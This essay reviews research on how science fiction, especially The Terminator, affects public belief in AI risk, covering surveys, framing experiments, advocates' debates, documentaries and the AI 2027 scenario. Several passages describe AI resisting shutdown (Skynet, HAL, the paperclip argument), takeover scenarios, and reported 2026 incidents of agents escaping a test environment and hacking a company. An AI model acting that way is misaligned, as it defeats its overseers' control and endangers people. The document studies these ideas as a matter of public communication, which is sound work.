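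When activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, critics accused them of using the name to scare people. Soon afterwards, the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a survey of 1,000 Americans, described on the blog Duck of Minerva, to test whether such wording affects opinion of the weapons. Half the respondents answered questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots", and the other half answered the same questions in dry military language. The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons whatever they were called, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

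With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the survey rules out a large effect but not a small one. A reader of the post had the opposite worry, that "killer robots" sounds like a comic book and makes a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But the phrase could have affected different people in opposite ways. If it alarmed 50 of the 500 people and led another 50 to take the issue less seriously, the average would hardly change.

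The word "robot" may matter more when people have no firm opinion yet. *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary of consumer research from the business school Esade, reports that people react much more negatively to labels that suggest a physical robot than to other labels for AI. But people already dislike the idea of a machine that decides whom to kill, so a frightening name adds little to their dislike.

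### Fans and people reminded of films

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether reminding people of films changes their opinion of autonomous weapons. They published the experiment in 2018 and describe it on the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

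The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the phrase "killer robots". But people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the most devoted fans were more opposed still if they had answered the film question first.

Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the reminder, so they could attribute differences between fans who received it and fans who didn't to the reminder. They could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched over their lives. Fans may have been more opposed because of the films, or because people who think a lot about dangerous technology also enjoy films about it.

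The result is plausible, since a reminder can only bring back what a person already remembers. But it depends on a small part of the sample. If the most devoted fans made up a tenth of it, there would have been only about 50 in each half, too few for a precise estimate. Few respondents cited science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. They mostly gave moral and tactical reasons, so Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves worried people more than the films did.

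These findings may not hold outside the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that nearly all experiments on public opinion of these weapons have used American respondents.

### Years of watching science fiction

A single reminder could have little effect even if decades of films have had a large one. Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to a kind of programme slowly shapes beliefs about the world. Researchers first applied it to television as a whole and later to particular genres. It predicts, for example, that people who watch a lot of crime drama will come to think violent crime is more common than it is.

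The theory's prediction for AI is less clear. Science fiction has Skynet and the murderous computer HAL, but it also has the helpful android Data in *Star Trek* and Iron Man's assistant Jarvis. A regular viewer could learn that AI is dangerous, that it is useful, or simply that it is coming.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used the same March 2020 survey as the Skynet experiment and interviewed 1,205 of the respondents again about six months later. In the first survey, they asked people what came to mind when they first thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* and Skynet were the most common examples, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named them. Far more (554) mentioned robots in general, and films may have partly shaped those answers too. People who mentioned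 science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than others.

Watching science fiction did not predict support for AI in the first survey, or a change in support by the second. Brewer and colleagues did find differences when they combined viewing with two other habits. The table shows their statistical model's predicted support for AI in the second survey, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

| | Seldom watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
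| --- | --- | --- |
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Regular viewers were more favourable to AI if they followed technology news, but less favourable if they often discussed technology. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news was mostly positive and helped fans see the menacing AIs in films as exaggerated. In their sample of 114 American news stories, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Conversations may have dwelt on the menacing AIs because they are more fun to talk about.

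These explanations are reasonable, but they are guesses because nobody recorded the conversations. The differences in the table also look more important than they are, because they describe people at the extremes of each habit. Adding all the combinations of habits to the model improved its ability to explain people's attitudes by less than one percentage point.

Later surveys found that science fiction fans were both keener on some technologies and more worried about them. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators in December 2022. Frequent viewers of science fiction scored about 0.4 points higher than people who seldom watched it on support for AI art, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also scored about 0.2 points higher on the belief that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

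The same survey included an experiment with Twitter posts, one of them from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about AI images that looked human-made. Reading this post lowered support for AI art by about 0.3 points, and the effect was stronger among people who watched more science fiction. These viewers evidently did not dismiss a real warning about AI, though it concerned artists' work and not the kind of danger shown in *The Terminator*.

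Another American survey, of 1,015 people in February 2024, measured how likely people thought it was that mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable) would be developed. People who get more absorbed in science fiction thought both were more likely, and were more supportive of terraforming. This fits the idea that absorbing stories make far-fetched things seem possible. But people can think a technology is possible without expecting it to cause a catastrophe, and the survey did not measure that expectation.

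### Why these surveys cannot settle the cause

Self-selection affects these surveys too, since people who love new technology may both watch more science fiction and support AI. The influence could also run the other way, if reading about AI makes people curious about films on the subject.

Interviewing the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did in 2020, solves only part of the problem. Fans who follow technology news might have become more favourable to AI that year anyway, perhaps because they were the first to try new products.

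People who have not been exposed to films about AI are also hard to find. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an American survey from 2016 in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Those people are likely to be unusual in other ways. They may also have been exposed indirectly, because images and ideas from the films circulate in stock photos, memes and everyday conversation, as Vicsek and Pinter note. If the films have influenced the whole culture, comparing fans with other people will miss most of the effect, just as comparing viewers of *The Day After* with non-viewers could miss the effect of the film's publicity.

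The surveys neither show nor rule out that science fiction has cultivated a fear of AI. They do suggest that the people who watch the most science fiction are not the most hostile to AI in general.

### A whole film, and two weeks to forget it

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who claims to be building a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. The two groups were equally absorbed in their films.

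Afterwards, the students who had seen the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people, scoring a full point higher than the others on a five-point scale. The immediate result is not surprising, since the film showed a robot caring for an old man, but the difference had hardly shrunk about two weeks later, at 0.97 points.

The film had no detectable overall effect on students' willingness to use such a robot, either immediately or two weeks later, but the experiment was so small that an effect of half a point could easily have gone undetected. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film made the idea of a robot clearer, students with a clearer idea found robots more compatible with their own lives, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so students who already liked robots may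 have reported both a clearer idea of them and more willingness to use them.

Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous technology might have had more negative results. If *The Terminator* works in a similar way, its viewers would keep a clear picture of a killer robot for at least two weeks, but the experiment gives no reason to think they would also expect to encounter one. The Budapest students could describe a machine uprising much more easily than they could believe in it, which suggests that a clear picture is not enough to make people believe in the danger.

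### The missing experiment on credibility

Nobody seems to have tested how a comparison with *The Terminator* affects both belief in a warning about AI and trust in the person giving it. Research from 2025 and 2026 comes close in several ways.

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups and in a dial test, which records people's reactions as they listen. In the second round, the script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. People responded by naming films and series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Mission: Impossible* and *The Terminator*, according to *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Engagious also found that people needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible to them.

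This suggests that mentioning Hollywood does not have to end a serious conversation. But the second round also added a new story about the AI company Hugging Face, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. To measure the effect of mentioning Hollywood, Engagious would have had to play some people the same script without the reference.

Other researchers have randomly varied a warning without using films. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four texts, such as an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a vivid scenario set in the near future. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI systems as if they were human changes people's views. In message tests with 1,063 people, *AI risk communication for public mobilization* found that risks to jobs and children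 were the most effective themes and the risk to humanity's existence was the least effective. The risk to humanity's existence could have done worst because it sounds like a film, but people might also find it too distant or too unpleasant to think about.

Belief in the danger is fairly easy to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which asked people before and after the event how great they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority the risk deserved. The audience was self-selected, but researchers could ask a random sample the same questions.

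Asking people why they reject a warning may not reveal whether films influenced them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans about a 2023 statement, signed by many AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Common reasons for disagreeing were that other problems mattered more and that AI was not a threat yet. Someone who dismissed the statement because it sounded like *The Terminator* could have given either reason, perhaps without noticing the film's influence.

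A better test would give a random sample the same short warning from the same named scientist, changing only what comes with it.

| Group | What comes with the warning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The scientist says the danger resembles *The Terminator* |
| 3 | The scientist says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* |
| 4 | A picture of a Terminator robot, which the scientist does not mention |
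| 5 | A picture of a real military robot |

The fifth group is included because any frightening picture might change people's answers. If the two pictures produced the same answers, the film would have added nothing to the effect of a frightening robot. People may blame a journalist for a silly picture but a scientist for a silly remark, so the second and fourth groups would show whether it matters who makes the comparison.

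Afterwards, everyone would rate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and the scientist's judgement, because the comparison could make the danger seem more likely but the scientist less serious. Researchers who measured only support for AI would miss this.

Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in total, to reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A second questionnaire two weeks later would show whether people still remembered the warning, the film or both. The researchers should also ask the first group, at the end, whether the warning had reminded them of a film. If most of them had thought of *The Terminator* unprompted, the experiment would underestimate the comparison's effect.

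## The dispute over comparing AI risk to The Terminator

People who warn about AI have had to guess whether comparisons with *The Terminator* help or harm their case, because no experiment has tested the effect on their credibility. Most of the prominent ones think the comparisons do harm. Journalists and friends usually bring up the film first, so much of the dispute is about how to respond.

### Why most advocates reject it

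A writer who posts as skluug collected several examples in *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI. In March 2021 Matt Yglesias, host of the podcast *The Weeds*, played a clip from *Terminator 2* for his guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, and asked whether this could really happen. Piper replied that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator* and that "all this crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on it. She said that people who picture robots that come to loathe humanity and shoot everyone will think the whole idea ridiculous.

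Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, objects mainly to the motive implied by the comparison. In a 2018 interview, he said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. He added that no sensible person on his side thinks computers will spontaneously start wanting to harm people.

Emilia Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She says people therefore imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malice. Her claim rests on memory, and a study of German newspapers found more people than robots in their pictures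 of AI. Still, pictures of a metal skeleton with a gun suggest that AI needs a body to be dangerous, whereas an AI with access to computer networks could do great harm without one.

The film also gives critics something easy to refute. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden complained that critics of the scientific work on superintelligent AI "often attack the plot of films" instead. Eden had co-edited a book in which known critics rebutted each essay, so he had read a lot of criticism. He said that most of the essayists had explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising. But he cited only two articles that attributed a film's plot to serious authors, one in *The Guardian* and one in *Ars Technica*, so it is hard to tell how common the mistake was.

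Eden thinks the real danger is indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and a far more intelligent AI might be just as careless about people.

### Present harms

Some critics object to any talk of machines wiping out humanity, however accurate, because it draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Ball (2026) makes this complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

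The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* raises a similar objection to American defence officials' use of films to explain what is at stake. If officials describe war with AI in terms of Terminators, they may obscure duller uses, such as software that analyses data or helps officers make decisions. For example, an official could sincerely promise never to build a Terminator while buying a program that suggests targets faster than anyone can check them.

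It is less clear that worrying about one danger makes the public worry less about others. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. However, the poll let respondents call everything on the list important rather than choose. The objection is more convincing when applied to newspaper space and research money, which are limited.

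### Skynet's motive

If Yglesias had asked skluug whether the danger in *The Terminator* was real, skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel. The post's case rests on two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. In skluug's view, these claims explain both why the danger might be real and why it makes a good plot. Skluug also argues that telling people they have the wrong idea, when they have understood the main point, makes them feel stupid.

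The dialogue in the films supports skluug on the question of hatred, since neither of the first two films mentions hatred when explaining why Skynet attacked. In the first, a soldier from the future says Skynet saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off.

Researchers make a similar argument, called instrumental convergence, that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same things. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's goal is to make paperclips. It can't make more of them once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death and nothing against them.

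| Step | Skynet in the films | The argument about real AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The military connects Skynet to its defences and takes human decisions out of the system | People give a capable AI control of important systems because it is useful |
| Growth | Skynet learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware | The AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, whether or not it is conscious |
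| Alarm | The operators try to pull the plug | The overseers see a problem and try to switch the AI off or change its goals |
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat | People could stop the AI from achieving its goal |
| Attack | Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends machines after the survivors | The AI removes or disables the people who could stop it, by some means that the argument does not specify |

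In the *Terminator* films, self-defence is what a machine would naturally do once it became self-aware, while researchers derive it from some other goal. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer to the researchers' argument. It turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Eden, who rejects the comparison with *The Terminator*, also names *2001* as a film with a subtler and more rational AI.

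The argument for AI risk can be wrong even if *The Terminator* matches it closely. Eden points out that one well-known version of the argument applies only to certain kinds of AI, such as systems that improve themselves and try to get as much as possible of whatever they value. If people build AI that works differently, the film and the argument could both be wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that even if an AI were superintelligent and had a motive, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human, and says he has never seen anyone do this well.

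Several opponents of the comparison seem to have misremembered the films. Piper spoke of loathing, and Eden calls Skynet malevolent. According to skluug, the journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article rejecting the comparison, described people deliberately building Skynet to slaughter others. Skluug concludes from such mistakes that the critics are objecting to something the films do not contain. But the mistakes are also a reason to avoid the comparison. If people who write about AI remember a machine that hates humanity, many of their listeners probably do too, and they will think of the film as they remember it.

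### What the film gets wrong

skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd, but says that people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* only want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that humans and machines are roughly evenly matched in the film, and the machines never do anything especially clever. A superintelligent AI might win before anyone knew there was a war. skluug says that if this objection is right, the real danger is "worse than Terminator". The comparison could therefore reassure people, especially those who remember that the human resistance was winning when Skynet sent its assassin back in time.

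The film also shows a single system taking over suddenly. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and attacks humanity on 29 August. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have described takeovers nearly as abrupt, but other researchers expect a more gradual loss of control. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described one future in which people gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, until nobody can steer society. This catastrophe would have no clear starting date, so someone watching for a sudden takeover like Skynet's could miss it.

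In another of Christiano's scenarios, many AI systems seek influence and take control after a breakdown. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion and presented the scenario as unlike *The Terminator*. Christiano replied that he meant power over resources of all kinds, including the military, which makes the scenario more like the film than Matthews thought.

### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky has another objection that would apply even to an accurate film that persuaded everybody. He has noticed that people respond to the idea of very intelligent AI by bringing up the nuclear war it causes in *The Terminator*. They know the story is made up, but they reason from it as if it had happened. A screenwriter's decision that Skynet would start a war is not evidence about what a real AI would do.

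Writers also have to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can give probabilities to many. Suppose an AI catastrophe were certain, and each of five features of the film had an independent, even chance of being part of it: a military AI, a single system, a sudden attack, nuclear weapons and a long war with robots. The chance of all five together would be one in 32, or about 3%. A critic who proved the film's version impossible would rule out only that 3%, though advocates still couldn't cite the film as a reason to expect any catastrophe.

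The comparison can therefore persuade people and still be a bad argument. Someone who comes to fear AI because of Skynet may be right, but a film about a helpful robot could change her mind just as easily. Yudkowsky also worries that a film determines which questions people ask, so that they discuss whether humans or machines would win, or which film the future will resemble, and never consider the different kinds of AI people might build.

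In most of the post, skluug uses the film as an illustration and gives separate reasons for thinking the danger is real. But skluug ends by saying that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might do so. People also write stories about ghosts, so the existence of these stories doesn't show that the danger is real.

skluug makes a better point about honesty. Some advocates reject the comparison because they are afraid of sounding crazy, and skluug thinks they should care more about whether it is true. Denying it may not even work, since people find *The Terminator* silly largely because an AI tries to exterminate humanity in it. An advocate who says the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes an AI exterminating humanity, is likely to leave listeners confused or suspicious.

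Speakers can meet both skluug's and Yudkowsky's objections by admitting that AI risk resembles *The Terminator* and then arguing that the danger is real without relying on the film. Listeners would not necessarily find them more credible. skluug hopes that fiction can also build political support and cites the asteroid films of 1998, although those films probably had little to do with NASA's decision to search for asteroids.

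### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons took the opposite approach from most people who warn about AI. Human Rights Watch used "killer robots" in the title of a 2012 report, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the following year. Charli Carpenter, whose survey found that the phrase barely affected public opinion, also interviewed leading campaigners and attended important campaign events while researching *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

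Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* attributed most of the science fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers, and much less to the organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But in February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published an article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website. Three months later she wrote "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch.

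Carpenter also noticed that the silliness that worries Piper could be useful. People who disagreed strongly about high-stakes subjects could joke about science fiction to ease the tension and briefly enjoy being fellow nerds. This may help among specialists who know the same films, but it is less likely to help an advocate on television, where viewers may remember only the joke.

Campaigners hoped the phrase would draw public attention to a complicated issue. Good Authority reports that journalists took it up and illustrated articles about a possible United Nations treaty with pictures of robots from the *Terminator* films. Nobody ran the same campaign under a plainer name, so there is no way to tell how much attention the phrase added, and the journalists might have used those pictures without it.

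The accusation of scaremongering may have hurt the campaign's standing, but the name evidently did not stop governments from meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, about a year after the campaign's launch.

This is encouraging for people who want to compare AI risk to *The Terminator*, but autonomous weapons are an easier case. Diplomats could discuss who should be responsible when a machine selects a target even if they didn't believe machines would ever rebel. A government would have to accept a much larger claim to restrict AI on the grounds that AI might exterminate humanity.

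### The charge of science fiction in late 2026

In September 2026, it became harder for sceptics to dismiss the danger as something from a film than it had been when Piper appeared on *The Weeds*. Ball describes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* how Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable". Edelson (2026) reports in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* that Anthropic's chief executive also warned of catastrophe if the companies did not slow down.

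Some critics still referred to the film in their replies. The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) granted that science fiction can be prescient, but said that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) addressed readers who were "steeped in dystopian movies" and might be thinking of building a bunker. The "yet" in its title is an example of temporal distancing, since it allows that the machines may come later.

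Other critics relied more on different arguments. Marcus called a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares entertaining science fiction and explained why he found its account of extinction unconvincing, but he also thought it had value as a call to take AI risk seriously. He argued that a decade of such warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. President Trump attacked the motives of people demanding restrictions, calling their demands "a sick conspiracy". Ortutay and Sanders report that he also opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

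Piper thought films made people dismiss the danger of AI, while Ball thinks the AI industry has exploited a long history of tales about intelligent machines to make people believe in that danger too readily. Stories could have either effect, depending on the person, and neither Piper nor Ball offers evidence on which is more common.

Calling AI risk science fiction has clearly not reassured the public. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's warning, so publicity about the warning may have raised the figures.

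Not all of this unease is about extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The poll does not show how many people shared Coxon's fear.

By then, people could also compare the film with a real incident. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reports that an AI agent went rogue and hacked into a startup in July 2026, on what some people called "Skynet Day". The incident makes it harder to dismiss every warning about rogue AI as fiction. But breaking into a company is far less serious than starting a nuclear war, as Skynet does in the film, and someone who hears about "Skynet Day" and then learns what happened may decide that the warnings are exaggerated.

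## Documentaries, realistic dramas and written scenarios about AI

A film-maker who thinks killer robots make people dismiss warnings about AI can leave the robots out. A documentary shows real people, a realistic drama sets invented events in something like the present day, and a written scenario describes imagined future events step by step, with dates. All three are meant to seem more realistic, although experiments on other stories suggest that presenting a story as fact hardly makes it more persuasive.

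| Form | Why people might believe it | What they must still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentary | The speakers are real, and many of them build or study AI | That the speakers' predictions are right |
| Realistic drama | The technology, the setting or the characters come from the real world | That the invented events could happen |
| Dated scenario | Readers can check the early steps against the news | That the later steps will follow |

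### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. According to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026), their answers range from an enthusiastic yes to a warning that AI "is the last mistake humans will ever get to make".

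In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) divide the film into four rounds of interviews. Roher first talks to people who expect disaster, and they convince him. His wife says she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to enthusiasts. He then turns to people who might help him choose between the two extremes, and concludes that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power. In the last round he interviews them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI.

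The film therefore gives viewers a guide who starts out knowing little. This suits a general audience, which Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* suggests Roher had in mind. His child also makes the danger feel closer by tying it to one person's lifetime. But Roher can film only people talking about a catastrophe, so viewers have to decide which of them to believe.

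Few people saw the film in cinemas. It took $1.27 million from 786 American cinemas in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 people, or roughly a thousandth of the audience of *The Day After*. Each cinema sold an average of about 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend.

Streaming may have reached many more people. The film was on Netflix by 15 September, and hundreds of millions of people could then watch it, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The number who did watch it could be far smaller.

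The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose three co-founders appear in *The AI Doc*, runs a campaign around the film. It asks supporters to share the film with five people and host screenings. Its page for the film offers a discussion guide and a report with seven principles for laws and product design, and invites visitors to join a movement. One principle is that companies should have to test AI products before releasing them. Viewers of earlier climate films often complained that nobody had told them what to do, so the campaign may help viewers who find it feel that they can make a difference.

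According to Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Tristan Harris, one of the co-founders, hopes the film will be like *An Inconvenient Truth* for AI. Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’* says he also links it to *The Day After*. In October he said on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that companies and countries race because each is afraid of losing to the others, and that they will behave differently once they are more afraid of everyone losing together. For this to work, the fear has to reach the people who control the race. A frightened public could put pressure on them, but *The Day After* frightened a far larger audience and hardly changed what people wanted the government to do.

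Nobody seems to have published a survey of *The AI Doc*'s viewers, so its effect on what they believe is unknown.

### Whether the film spreads hype

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, gave Roher an interview because she thought he wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. She and Decca Muldowney concluded that the film instead spreads hype from both those who fear AI and those who sell it. They object that Roher leaves false or inflated statements unchallenged, such as one speaker's claim that AI makes pictures "from scratch", when it learns to make them from enormous collections of existing pictures. They also point out that some interviews presented as later reuse footage from earlier ones, so Roher's journey did not happen in the order shown.

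These are fair criticisms of the film as journalism. The claim that it helps AI companies is harder to establish. Muldowney and Bender note that the companies' publicity teams were reportedly impressed, and a panel at Dartmouth College said after a screening in May that such hype and anxiety bring the companies investment and contracts. The film could well convince viewers that AI is both more dangerous and more powerful, which could lead them to buy shares in AI companies or to want strict regulation. Nobody has counted how many viewers reacted in either way.

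Muldowney and Bender wrote in January 2026 that some of the technology in the film was imaginary. Their criticism became somewhat weaker in July, when autonomous agents created by OpenAI's researchers escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

At the premiere, Roher called the documentary "really a film about my family", according to Sundance's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. This aim is more personal than informing the public about AI, and it explains why he follows his own fears so closely. But the complaint about unchallenged claims still stands, since viewers may treat what an expert says in a documentary as fact.

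Bender much preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, another 2026 documentary in which she appears. Its director, Valerie Veatch, interviewed about three dozen experts and used archive film to connect AI with the history of eugenics. She also covered environmental damage and exploited workers. Both films feature real experts, yet their audiences could leave with opposite ideas of which dangers matter.

Some documentaries feature speakers who are especially hard to dismiss. Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* presents scientists and entrepreneurs who changed their minds about AI, starting with Geoffrey Hinton (reviewed in Weitzman, 2026). A pioneer who warns against his own work has no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers, although film-makers can also find pioneers who are not worried.

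Netflix's 27-minute documentary *AI Gone Wild*, released on 12 October, reconstructs the Hugging Face break-in of three months earlier. According to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), hundreds of agents took some 17,000 actions over two days. The producers based the agents' behaviour on a report by METR, an independent AI evaluator, but used AI to create a different voice for each agent, to convey that the agents disagreed with one another and used words of awe and surprise. The voices make the agents easier to follow, but may lead viewers to think of them as people with feelings, which the record of an attack cannot establish.

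### Slaughterbots and Artificial

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute to support a ban on autonomous weapons. An executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the head. Fictional news reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the film shows the result of combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist.

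Supporters of a ban showed the film to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017, and it drew millions of views online. No audience study of it is widely known, and view counts cannot show whether people came to expect such attacks or support a ban.

The film did shift its critics' arguments to weapons and defences, much as *A House of Dynamite* later prompted argument about interceptors. Paul Scharre wrote a rebuttal in *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that much of the technology was within reach, but doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones, that defences against them would fail, or that terrorists could get hold of them in large numbers. Russell and colleagues published a reply. This exchange is useful for specialists, but it offers little evidence of how the film affected other viewers.

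*Artificial* (2026), Luca Guadagnino's drama about the rise of OpenAI, also bases its characters on real people. In *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, Bogen (2026) describes the film's Sam Altman, played by Andrew Garfield, as a schemer and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as the hero who struggles almost alone to stop a dangerous technology. Bogen writes that the film presents AI as an extension of its developers' ambition, without their hesitation or compassion.

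A viewer could believe every scene of the film and still not expect AI to kill anyone. The film might lower trust in the people who run AI companies without changing how likely a catastrophe seems, so a survey would need to measure both.

Amazon MGM Studios paid for the $40 million film and then shelved it because of Amazon's business ties with OpenAI, Bogen reports. Other large studios also avoided it. The distributor Neon bought the rights, and the October premiere at the New York Film Festival was the most sought-after screening in the city that week. The row was certainly good publicity. It may also have made the film seem more believable, since people may assume a company would only suppress a story that was true, but no survey of the film's viewers seems to have appeared.

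### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years as if they had already happened. It starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito. By early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated its programming, and China steals its AI. The company's AIs then improve themselves faster and faster, and its staff find signs that the AIs have goals of their own. A committee must decide whether to slow down. People survive in the ending where it does, but in the one where it keeps racing, the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030.

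Unlike a general warning, the dates and steps place the danger in the near future and connect it to products readers already use. They also show how today's chatbots could lead to the end of humanity, the part of the argument that many people find hard to believe. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more willing to read it to the end. He gives much of the credit for AI 2027's success to the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

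Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and *AI 2027* similarly gives reasons for each step in its story.

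Lifland accepts that most of the details will turn out to be wrong. For example, the authors had to choose particular goals for their AIs, and he recalls giving that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. But a story made only of likely events would also mislead. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always chose the most likely outcome would leave it out of a three-year story, even though the chance of its happening at least once in that time is about two in three.

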